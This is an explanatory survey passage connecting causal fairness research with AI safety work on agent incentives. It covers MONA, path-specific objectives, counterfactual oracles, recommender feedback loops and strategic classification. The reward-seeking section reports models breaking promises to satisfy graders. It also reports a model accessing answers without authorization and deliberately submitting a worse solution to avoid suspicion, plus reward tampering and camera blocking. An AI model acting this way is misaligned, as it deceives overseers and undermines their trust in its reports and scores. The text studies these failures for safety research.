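In the other game, one agent sees a number and the other has to guess it. The first agent gets points only by influencing the guess, usually by helping. With that influence removed, it learned nothing. Shielding, which checks each new policy for deception and keeps the last honest one if the check fails, worked better. The shielded agent learned the best honest policy in both games. But it needed an honest policy to start from, and the check went through every possible situation, which is feasible only in tiny games.

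### MONA and causal diagrams

Sebastian Farquhar also led the 2025 work on MONA, the method that trains an agent on one step at a time and uses an overseer's judgment to reward foresight. MONA excludes far more than a path-specific objective does, because it removes the reward for everything the agent's action causes in later steps, whether or not delicate states are involved. Designers therefore don't have to identify delicate states or estimate counterfactuals. However, the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which human experts at first took for a blunder. They advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought better monitoring would be enough.

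Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove which control incentives MONA removes, but the training algorithm itself doesn't use a causal graph. They also observe that the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks is a special case of MONA.

The MONA loan experiment includes a causal test like those in fairness research. In the simulated data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the model with ordinary training did much worse, so it had been using nationality. In one case it had described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, without mentioning nationality as a reason. The change did not affect the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

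MONA also prevented sensor tampering in a game where a camera watches an agent push boxes into a hole. The agent should push in one box, but can earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, analyzed the published data for a neural network version of the agent. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera 91.5 percent of the time. With MONA, it blocked the camera 0 percent of the time and did the intended task 99.9 percent of the time.

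That overseer had perfect foresight. When Heath replaced it with a model trained to predict good and bad behavior, the agent still never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may not have learned enough to block the camera or do the task. The result therefore doesn't show whether an imperfect overseer is safe.

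### Do trained models seek reward?

Incentive diagrams show what would benefit an optimal agent, but a real model might get high rewards without having any notion of reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) therefore measures how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what earns reward from the grader, the program that scores it in training.

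Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, while the other's swapped the two preferences. Both copies then received a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models came from two points in a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

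| Broke the promise | Grader said to reward task completion | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

On 14 coding tests, which measured choices such as single or double quotation marks, the grader's influence over the model also tended to grow during training, while the relative influence of users, leaders and the law changed comparatively little. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. The contrast between paired copies is hard to explain as a wish to please users or developers, because the documents gave those groups the opposite preference. But the study covers only coding tasks, and the o3 versions without safety training aren't the ones OpenAI released.

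Models also tamper with graders, which is different from following a grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four training games with loopholes, one of which allowed reward tampering. Language models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being instructed to.

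Reward seeking may not be a general result of reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 findings. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 3, 2026) proposes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which might help explain why the two models turned out so differently.

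## Do forbidden causal paths unify discrimination, manipulation and reward tampering?

A hiring model that responds to gender, a recommender that polarizes its users and an agent that rewrites its own score seem to share a fault. In each case, something has influence along a causal path where it should have none. If that fully explains what is wrong in each case, one theory could cover all three. Carey hopes that comparing specifications for fair AI with those for controllable AI will yield general principles for designing safe systems.

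Farquhar and colleagues already treat reward tampering and the manipulation of users' preferences as the same problem. They built their framework for agents that influence a delicate state, so this table extends it by including discrimination.

| Wrong | Source | Forbidden path | Target | Who declares the path forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Sensitive attribute | Gender → hiring, directly or through a proxy such as a name | The decision | Legislators and courts, or the analyst who labels the paths |
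| Manipulation | The agent's decision | Posts → user's opinions → clicks | The agent's utility | Designers or regulators |
| Reward tampering | The agent's decision | Action → reward function → reward | The agent's utility | Designers |

In every row, the wrong is a path-specific effect of the source on the target, so the mathematics is the same. For example, 10 points of the earlier hiring gap come directly from gender, and the recommender gains 4 clicks through the user's opinions.

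Discrimination, manipulation and reward tampering can each be ruled out if the causal graph has no forbidden path. The remedy for all three seems to be training the system so that the forbidden path doesn't influence its behavior. In all three cases, the main obstacle is that experiments often can't measure the effect along that path.

### Paths into a decision and paths out of it

Discrimination concerns the causes of a decision, while manipulation and reward tampering concern its effects and whether the agent benefits from them. This difference affects which remedy is appropriate.

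The forbidden path in hiring ends at the decision, so a model that stops responding to gender along that path no longer has the forbidden effect. A path-specific objective removes a recommender's incentive to change people's opinions, but its recommendations can still influence them.

Farquhar and colleagues compare this with computer security. Making people type "Delete my_repo" before deleting files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, while a secret password helps against both. Removing the motive protects only against deliberate influence, so it probably works better for a reward function stored in a protected file than for a teenager's opinions, which are easier to change by accident.

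Discrimination has the opposite problem, in that an objective free of the forbidden influence can still produce a model that has it. The earlier résumé model marked down everyone with a statistics degree even when it learned from fair scores. Since the objective was already fair, the designer would have to change the model's inputs or constrain its predictions.

### Intention

American employment law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. One is disparate treatment, which came up in the case of the two Berkeley universities. The other is disparate impact, which means using a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than another without adequate justification.

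The leading case on disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, from 1971. The company required a high school diploma or passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they were related to job performance. The Supreme Court ruled that a lack of discriminatory intent did not excuse the requirements. Congress wrote the doctrine into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. In 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to deprioritize such cases, but workers can still bring them.

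Causal fairness definitions can represent both intentional and unintentional discrimination. In the Griggs case, race affected schooling and schooling affected hiring, and counterfactual fairness counts that path as unfair whether or not anyone meant to exclude Black workers. An instrumental control incentive is narrower because it excludes side effects, and it is closer to the legal idea of intent.

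*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knows it will happen, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

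Intention also depends on what the agent believes, whereas incentives depend on how the world really works. In another of their examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but didn't intend to kill him that way.

Ward and colleagues prove that their definition of intention has the same graphical test as the instrumental control incentive. Carey proposes a second definition, which he calls subtractive, and it has the same graphical test. Under Carey's definition, an agent intends to influence a variable if its policy would do no better than an alternative without that influence. The two definitions can still disagree about a given system. In the recommender example, angry posts polarize the user and get 8 clicks, while calm posts get 5.

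| Definition | Comparison | Does it apply to polarizing the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental control incentive | Angry posts would get 4 clicks, not 8, if the user's opinions stayed mild | Yes |
| Intention, Ward and colleagues | Calm posts would get only 2 clicks if the user became polarized anyway | No |
| Intention, Carey's subtractive version | Angry posts would get 4 clicks if the user's opinions stayed mild, fewer than the 5 from calm posts | Yes |

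The middle answer seems wrong, since the recommender chooses angry posts only because they polarize the user. Ward and colleagues' fuller definition lets several outcomes count together as reasons, but it gives the same answer here. The graph alone does not show this disagreement.

Manipulation doesn't always require an incentive. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe it in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They point out that a system may fail to act on an incentive, and that a language model can learn manipulative behavior by imitating people on the internet, regardless of what its objective rewards.

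The law on manipulation is also divided over intent. Carroll and colleagues report that market manipulation must be intentional to be illegal in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. The EU's AI Act bans certain "purposefully manipulative" techniques. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) links "purposefully" to intent, which separates deliberate from incidental manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that foreseeable harm could be enough, as in negligence, or that a system could inherit its designer's intention.

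### The impact incentive

Carey's impact incentive is an attempt to cover side effects. Let W be the variable of concern, π′ a baseline policy, δ a measure of distance and c a threshold greater than zero. There is an impact incentive on W if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[δ(W under π, W under π′)] > c

For example, in a version of the recommender example with different numbers, a user with mild opinions clicks 6 times on angry posts and 5 times on calm ones. The company rewards predicted clicks from a mild user, so there is no instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. The best policy is still to show angry posts, which polarize the user. If mild opinions count as 0, polarized opinions count as 1, and the baseline is showing calm posts, then the distance is 1, so there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 1.

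The graphical test requires only that W and some utility both lie downstream of the decision, so W doesn't have to affect the utility. This makes the concept less sensitive to how the analyst draws the agent. Carey credits Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with an example about Q-learning, in which a system learns to estimate the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the analyst draws the whole system as an agent that seeks real reward, it can have an instrumental control incentive on the next state of the world. If the analyst draws only the part that picks the highest estimate, the next state is a side effect and the instrumental control incentive disappears, although the machine hasn't changed. An impact incentive is possible in both drawings.

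The drawback is that almost everything an agent can affect passes the test, so the results depend mostly on the choice of baseline, distance and threshold.

Carey doesn't connect the impact incentive with disparate impact, but an earlier example suggests how one might. In it, a company hired exactly the applicants with PhDs, who were 70 percent of the men and 50 percent of the women. Suppose this is the company's only optimal policy and the baseline is a lottery, which produces no gap in hiring rates. The optimal policy produces a gap of 20 points, so the company has an impact incentive on the gap for any threshold below 20. American regulators also use a threshold. They generally treat a hiring rate below four fifths of another group's as evidence of disparate impact, and here the women's rate is about 71 percent of the men's.

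But if an employer's objective covers only legitimate needs, the impact incentive tends to be present when the employer has a legal defense and absent when it doesn't. An employer can defend a practice by showing that the job requires it, and the plaintiff can answer that another practice would serve the employer's needs with a smaller gap. If every optimal policy produces a large gap, there is an impact incentive, but the plaintiff will struggle to find such an alternative. If some optimal policy avoids the gap, there is no impact incentive, but an employer who refuses to switch to that policy risks liability. This mismatch is not a flaw in the concept, which is used to predict what training will produce, while courts judge whether the employer should have done something else.

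An impact measure, the usual remedy for side effects, subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward when W moves away from its baseline value. This creates another problem, because the agent then has a reason to control W to keep it at that value. Carey thinks this is appropriate when designers know how the variable should behave, for instance if they want a recommender to counteract extremist content that other people post. If they only want the recommender not to manipulate people, he prefers a path-specific objective, which lets users discover new interests.

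American courts have faced a similar conflict. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment. The city had a reason to act on race because it was trying to keep the gap small.

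### What makes a path wrong

The philosopher Deborah Hellman compares a school principal who seats students on the left or right of an auditorium by last name with one who seats them by race. The causal graphs of the two cases have the same structure, with one arrow from a characteristic to a seat, and the seats may be equally good. Most people object only to the seating by race. Hellman argues that seating by race demeans people because of the history and social meaning of racial segregation. Other philosophers say discrimination is wrong because of the decision maker's prejudice or the harm to the victims. A causal graph can represent some harms, but it can't show which of these explanations is correct.

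The same problem arises for manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe a program that chooses the order of math exercises to help students learn. It succeeds by changing what students believe, so its diagram has the same shape as the recommender's, with a path from exercises through beliefs to reward. Forbidding this path would make the program useless, though some researchers would count all intentional influence as manipulation.

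Carroll and colleagues think covertness usually distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. People who know about an influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users toward an objective hidden from them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* notes that this doesn't fit guilt trips, whose victims may fully understand what is happening. An analyst could add a node for what the user knows, but would still have to decide how much the user must know for the influence not to count as covert.

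The baseline also depends on a judgment, because calculating how a user's opinions would have changed without the recommender requires choosing what replaces it. The options Carroll and colleagues list are random posts, posts in chronological order, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all. Some of these might make users more polarized, or push them to the left or right, and those changes would count as natural in the calculation.

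In reward tampering, the forbidden path can carry influence that designers want. In the game with rocks and diamonds, an agent can change its reward function by walking past the user, who then corrects its reward weights, or by stepping on a square that flips a weight. The designers approve of the correction because the user made it.

Tampering also differs from discrimination and manipulation in that it need not wrong anybody. An agent that uses a bug in Super Mario to set its own score has failed to play the game. The same kind of failure could be catastrophic in a system that runs a power plant, but it would be bad because of its consequences, not because the agent treated someone unfairly.

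The most promising common explanation is that a forbidden path stands for a reason that a role excludes. Farquhar and colleagues mention that designers may exclude some considerations to keep roles separate, much as people may ask judges to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. This idea extends naturally to all three wrongs. A hiring manager should choose people for their ability, not their race; a recommender should earn clicks by finding good posts, not by changing the reader; and an agent should earn reward by doing its task, not by editing its score. The idea doesn't explain disparate impact, though, because Duke Power lost its case without any finding that it had acted for a forbidden reason.

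## Strategic behavior and feedback loops

Duke Power's diploma requirement gave workers who wanted better jobs a reason to go back to school. Schooling might have made them better at the work, or only helped them meet the requirement. Most causal definitions of fairness leave out such responses because they treat the people a model judges as fixed. Loans also change borrowers' finances, and a published forecast can change the event it predicts.

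### Gaming and improvement

Strategic classification is prediction about people who change their features in response to the classifier. The usual model assumes that a person with features x knows the scoring rule f and picks the change a that maximizes

f(x + a) − c(a; x)

where c is the cost of the change. Much early work treated these changes as cheating and looked for classifiers that resist them. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, presented at ICML in 2020, distinguish between improvement, which raises the outcome Y that the classifier predicts, and gaming, which raises only the prediction.

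In their example, a software company favors job applicants who contribute to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. If contributing builds skill, the company gets better engineers. If skilled people simply tend to contribute more, it gets more contributions from the same engineers. The improvement that a classifier causes is

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

To see how this works, let X be how much an applicant practices, Y the applicant's skill and Z the number of open-source contributions, with independent background factors u, v and w:

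X = u

Y = X + v

Z = Y + w

Practice causes skill, while contributions are only an effect of skill. The table shows how applicants respond to different scores. In the first two rows, changing either feature by an amount a takes effort a²/2. In the last row, practice makes contributing easier, so changing practice by a and contributions by b takes effort (a² − ab + 1.25b²)/2.

| Score | Change in practice | Change in contributions | Change in skill |
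|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Contributions | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Contributions, when practice makes contributing easier | +0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |

The last row, adapted from an example by Miller and colleagues, shows that a score based only on a symptom can still reward improvement if the easiest way to change the symptom involves changing the cause.

The company may not be able to tell from its records which feature is the cause. If u, v and w are normally distributed, the reversed graph, in which contributions build skill and skilled people practice more, fits the same data perfectly. If the reversed graph is the correct one, the company should reward contributions.

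Miller and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable. Suppose a designer can always find a classifier that causes improvement, or correctly report that none exists. Anyone who knows which variables are directly connected can then use the designer to find the direction of every arrow:

1. Take a connected pair, such as practice and skill. Ask the designer for a classifier that improves skill when practice is the only thing people can afford to change.
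2. If practice affects skill, such a classifier exists, and the designer will find one.
3. If skill affects practice, changing practice can't change skill, and the designer will report failure.

The proof assumes that people can always raise the average value of a variable by changing one of its causes. This assumption fails if, for example, practice helps half the people and harms the other half equally, and nobody can tell them apart. The theorem also doesn't imply that designing good incentives is impossible. The company could run an experiment by paying some engineers to practice more.

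Miller and colleagues define gaming from the decision maker's point of view, but acknowledge that the word often carries a moral judgment. They cite an argument that gaming a rule can be a legitimate way for people to get some control over it. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) offers a learning algorithm for cases in which some features cause the outcome and others only correlate with it. The algorithm has to anticipate both how people will change their features and how those changes will affect the outcome.

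### When a fair loan does harm

Feedback can also come from the decision itself. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies a bank whose loans change its customers' credit scores. In the paper's simulation, a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, so a loan raises a person's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank needs a higher chance to profit, above 80 percent if a default costs it four times what it earns from a repaid loan.

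Here is an invented group of 100 applicants under those terms.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants | Expected change in score per loan | Bank's expected profit per loan (a repaid loan earns 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 20 | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 40% | 60 | −60 | −2.0 |

Without a legal constraint, the bank lends to the top 20 applicants, and the group's average score rises by 10.5 points. Lending to the top 40 would raise it by 12. Suppose the law requires demographic parity, which here means an equal lending rate in both groups. The other group is ten times as large, and 70 percent of its members have a 95 percent chance of repaying. To keep those profitable loans, the bank lends to 70 percent of the smaller group as well, including 30 people who will probably default. The smaller group's average score falls by 6 points.

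Liu and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of the population and lending to it at the other group's rate would lower its average score. Equal opportunity requires the bank to lend to the same share of those who would repay in each group. It can also do harm, and neither criterion is always safer. A bank that only maximizes profit never lowers a group's average score, as long as every loan that is profitable for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score.

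"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" tests lending rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When the bank's loss on a default was four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as maximizing profit. When the loss was ten times the profit, no criterion did harm, because the bank was so cautious that pressure to lend more mostly helped the group. Fairness rules also look better if the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group will repay.

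The model covers a single round of lending and assumes that a rejection leaves a person's score unchanged. It requires an estimate of a loan's effect on a score, which a bank can study, and avoids one of the hardest parts of causal fairness, estimating the effect of race on everything else in a person's file. Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender with a good estimate of the loan's effect could drop the fairness constraint and maximize the group's average score for a limited loss of profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a model with an unfair long-term impact below a limit the user chooses.

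*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) rewrites Liu's model of bank lending and several similar models as structural causal models. A new lending rule is then an intervention that replaces the function that turns an applicant's features into a decision. A causal influence diagram leaves this same function unspecified, and the agent's policy fills it in.

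The causal graph can help correct for missing data. A bank that has lent mostly to people with high scores has little data on whether people with low scores would repay. Creager and colleagues used the graph to show that the applicant's score and group satisfy the back-door criterion, which justified a standard correction. In simulations, this correction gave more accurate estimates of how a new lending rule would perform than an ordinary regression did, and it led to better rules.

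They also added a credit bureau that raises every score below 600 to 600, so that more minority applicants get loans. If the bank's cutoff for the minority group was below 600, the group's average outcome got worse, because the bank now lent to people who were less likely to repay than their raised scores suggested. When they ran the model for many rounds with slightly wrong repayment estimates, the bank's profits barely changed, but the effects on each group's scores changed a lot. A bank could therefore use a bad model for years without noticing the problem in its accounts.

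Another model they rewrote, by Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues, describes a service, such as speech recognition, that retrains on data from its own users. People it serves badly tend to leave, so its minority user groups shrink. Overall accuracy can then rise because fewer of the remaining users are served badly.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Performative prediction generalizes these cases. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey, credits the framework to a 2020 paper by Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues. Ordinary machine learning looks for a model θ with a low average loss on a fixed distribution of data. Here the distribution D(θ) depends on which model one deploys, so the quantity to minimize is

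Risk(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as an intervention in Pearl's sense, with the prediction itself as one cause of the outcome. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes delayed impact as another name for performative prediction.

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining doesn't change it. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower risk, counting the effect each model has on the data. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that an optimal model is always at least as accurate as a stable one.

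*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives an example from AI safety research that fits this framework, in which a forecaster's predictions influence investors and customers. Publishing a forecast changes a company's profit to 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. If the company would have earned 6, a forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Retraining on that result gives a forecast of 7.8 and a profit of 8.88. Repeated retraining moves the forecast toward 10.5, which would produce a profit of exactly 10.5.

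Performative prediction counts 10.5 as a perfect prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke see a system that earns its reward by influencing the world, and they worry about what a much more capable system would do. It could phrase its answers to bring about whatever it predicted, or persuade its users to give it more control. In a causal influence diagram of such a system, a path runs from the answer through its readers and the state of the world to the reward. Everitt and colleagues (2019) used their test for value of control to study the incentive to influence the world in this way.

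### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle, earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Let E be a rare random event, called an erasure, in which the system's answer o goes to an automatic checker and people never see it. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question and S is a score such as −(F − o)². The best answer is then E[F | E], the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees the answer.

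They trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero on the erased forecasts but stayed high on the published ones. For the company above, it learned to forecast 6, and the company then earned 7.8. The loss of accuracy on forecasts that people use is intentional.

A prediction that makes itself false can be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants such predictions, because a warning is meant to prevent what it describes. A counterfactual oracle describes the disaster that would happen if nobody read its warning.

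The design has several limits:

- It works only for questions that an automatic system can check. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useless unless somebody actually tests the treatment after an erasure.
- The checker itself must be impossible to manipulate.
- After an erasure, people mustn't put the same question to a second oracle. The first would anticipate this and predict a world that the second one had influenced.

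*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning, so people don't have to throw away real answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal restricts the system to a short list of harmless answers. Such a system can still be dangerous if choosing an answer can make it come true, as when it predicts which stock will rise most.

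### Systems that gain by shifting their own data

Many companies run systems that learn from the people they influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when such a system will learn to improve its results by changing the data it receives. The paper distinguishes an incentive that is present, meaning that the behavior would improve performance, from one that is revealed, meaning that the training method would teach the behavior to a capable enough system. The graphical tests for agent incentives cover only whether an incentive is present.

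In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended prediction is zero for each. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is always zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both gives an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number every round raises the error on that number to about 1.25, but it removes the error on the first from the next round on, so the total falls to about 1.25.

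In performative prediction, a model is stable if retraining it on the data its deployment produces would not improve it, and optimal if no other model would have a lower loss once deployed. An honest predictor is stable in this sense, while the optimal model may lower its loss by changing the outcomes it predicts. Krueger and colleagues analyze the same mathematical object, but they treat reaching this optimum as a danger and count a program that finds it as having failed, whereas the performative prediction literature treats it as the goal.

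Ordinary training passed the test because it adjusts predictions using only the current error. Population-based training, which keeps replacing the worst of many copies with the best, changed the result. Copies that had used the trick had easier data, so they did better and spread. In a second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should always defect, and without the selection step it almost always did. With a large population and frequent selection, it often learned to cooperate with its future self. Q-learning also cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs without selection, but only from a particular starting point.

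Krueger and colleagues then ran the news recommender simulation that Farquhar and colleagues later used to test path-specific objectives. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and made users' interests drift faster and further. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. Only recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate caused this extra drift. Weaker ones caused less drift with population-based training than without it.

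The goal was the same in every run, and only the training method differed. An analyst could capture this in a causal influence diagram by drawing the selection process as part of the agent, but would first have to realize that the process mattered. Krueger and colleagues tried to fix the problem by rotating the copies among separate environments, so that when one copy improved its environment, another copy got the benefit. This nearly eliminated the problem in both tests but did not work in the recommender simulation.

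### Recommenders and changing tastes

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), from DeepMind, studies how fast a recommender can push a user's interests to extremes. In its simulation, clicking on an item shifts the user's interest in it by a fixed amount that differs between items, and ignoring the item shifts it by the same amount in the opposite direction. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, interest in an item shown forever will drift without limit, so the recommender controls only how fast this happens.

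They compared five recommenders, each choosing 5 of 100 items at every step for 5,000 steps. Drift was fastest with the recommender that always showed the items that clicks made most appealing, which was also the best policy for getting clicks in the long run. Next came a recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests, then two standard learning algorithms, and finally random choice. This ranking agrees with the causal influence diagram of the polarizing recommender, in which the user's opinions are a means to clicks. Constantly adding new items and continuing to choose some at random slowed or stopped the drift. Adding only a little randomness to the recommender that knew the user's interests sped up the drift, because it sometimes turned up items for which interest drifted faster.

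Both simulations assume that exposure changes taste, but the evidence on real users is mixed. Both papers cite a 2015 study by Facebook researchers. Jiang and colleagues stress its finding that people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did, while Krueger and colleagues stress that the algorithm's effect was almost as large as the effect of who a person's friends were. These findings are compatible, but neither shows how much a recommender changes what people want.

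### How the models correspond

| Model | Who acts | What feeds back | What counts as harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic classification (Miller and colleagues) | The people being scored | Their changed features | A higher score without a better outcome |
| Delayed impact (Liu and colleagues) | The lender | Borrowers' credit scores | A fall in a group's average score |
| Performative prediction | Whoever deploys the model | The distribution of data | Prediction error |
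| Question answering (Armstrong and O'Rourke) | The AI system | The world's reaction to the answer | Manipulation of the readers |
| Shifting one's own data (Krueger and colleagues) | The learning system | Its future users and their interests | Accuracy gained by changing the users |
| Feedback loops (Jiang and colleagues) | The recommender and the user | The user's interests | Interests that drift to extremes |

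In strategic classification, the person being scored games the score, whereas in the safety models the AI system does. An applicant who pads a record of contributions and a recommender that polarizes its users both raise a score without improving what it should measure. But the applicant is a person with a right to respond to the rules, so the designer tries to steer the response toward real improvement. With the recommender, the designer wants to remove the incentive to polarize. Miller and colleagues' argument plausibly applies to recommenders too, since a company that can't tell whether angry posts make users angry or merely attract angry users can't tell whether its objective rewards manipulation.

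The safety remedies are a poor fit for Liu's bank. The bank earns nothing from a change in its borrowers' scores, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them. A path-specific objective that treated the scores as a delicate state would therefore leave its lending unchanged. The harm is a side effect of the lending, and Carey's impact incentive could describe it.

Krueger's recommender and Hashimoto's speech recognition service are the closest match. In both, accuracy rises when the people whom the system predicts badly stop using it. A company running such a service has reason to worry both about which groups would leave, as Hashimoto and colleagues did, and about whether the system would learn to drive people away, as Krueger and colleagues did.

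### What the papers cite

The fairness and safety researchers made little use of each other's results. Liu and colleagues cite Kusner, Kilbertus and Nabi but no work on AI safety, and the first paper on causal influence diagrams appeared a year later. Miller and colleagues mention that paper in one sentence, noting that it studies the incentives of decision makers, while their own paper studies the incentives of the people being judged. Creager and colleagues also mention it in one sentence, as work on AI safety outside fairness. Neither group uses its theorems.

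In the other direction, Krueger and colleagues cite Everitt, Carey and Armstrong, but not Hashimoto's paper or any work on strategic classification, delayed impact or performative prediction. Jiang and colleagues cite no work on fairness, safety or causal inference, although Chiappa, a coauthor, was working on path-specific fairness at the time. Some of these researchers were in personal contact, since Everitt and colleagues thank Jiang, Chiappa and Armstrong in their 2019 paper for discussions or comments on drafts.

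*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) cites both Jiang and colleagues' paper and work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan on how classifiers lead people to invest effort. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the framework to adversarial attacks, which fool a model by changing its input slightly, and to algorithmic recourse, which tells rejected applicants what they could change to be accepted. Both involve looking for the smallest change that produces a different decision. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) proposes rating models by how strongly they can change their environment and how serious the changes would be. Farquhar and colleagues' conditions for delicate states similarly concern whether influence on a part of the world is likely to do harm, but they are meant for designing an agent's objective, while the ratings are meant for governance decisions.

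## When the causal graph is unknown or disputed

Most of the methods described so far start from a graph that somebody has drawn, and one missing arrow can reverse their conclusions. In the graph for the earlier grade prediction example, race affects which high school a student attends but gender doesn't, so the model has no incentive to be counterfactually unfair by gender.

Suppose gender does affect the school, for instance because girls more often attend well-funded single-sex schools. School resources then become Q = 2A + G + u, where A is race and G is 1 for girls. The best prediction still rises one for one with Q, so switching a student's gender changes it by one point, and a response incentive on gender is now possible. Gender still doesn't help predict the grade once the model has the school as an input, so a developer who trusted the old graph might delete gender from the inputs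 and wrongly conclude that the model was fair to girls and boys.

Data may not settle which graph is right. For example, a university has records only of people who applied. Suppose girls at poorly funded schools apply more often than boys there, while at well-funded schools girls and boys apply equally often. Gender and school will then be correlated among applicants even if neither affects the other, because applying is a collider, affected by both gender and school. This kind of selection can also hide a real effect.

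### Satisfying several models at once

In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) look for predictors that are roughly fair under several causal models. Experts may disagree about which arrows exist, which hidden variables matter or which paths should count. For example, someone who believes in strict meritocracy may refuse to adjust the hours a student studied, even if race affected them. Although this is a disagreement about values, the method represents that person's view as another causal model.

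A useful predictor usually can't be exactly fair under all the models. In the example of the two language groups, their schools differ by 5 units of resources on average. One expert thinks group membership causes the whole gap, while another thinks it causes 2 units and region explains the rest. If a student switches groups, the predictor Ŷ = wQ − kA changes by 5w − k under the first model and 2w − k under the second. Both changes are zero only if w = 0, which means ignoring the school. With w = 1 and k = 3.5, the prediction changes by 1.5 points under either model.

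Russell and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance ε:

1. Fit each causal model to the data.
2. Use each model to generate a counterfactual version of every person.
3. Train a predictor on its ordinary loss plus a penalty whenever its outputs for a person and a counterfactual version differ by more than ε.
4. Choose the smallest penalty weight that keeps at least 95 percent of people within the tolerance under every model.

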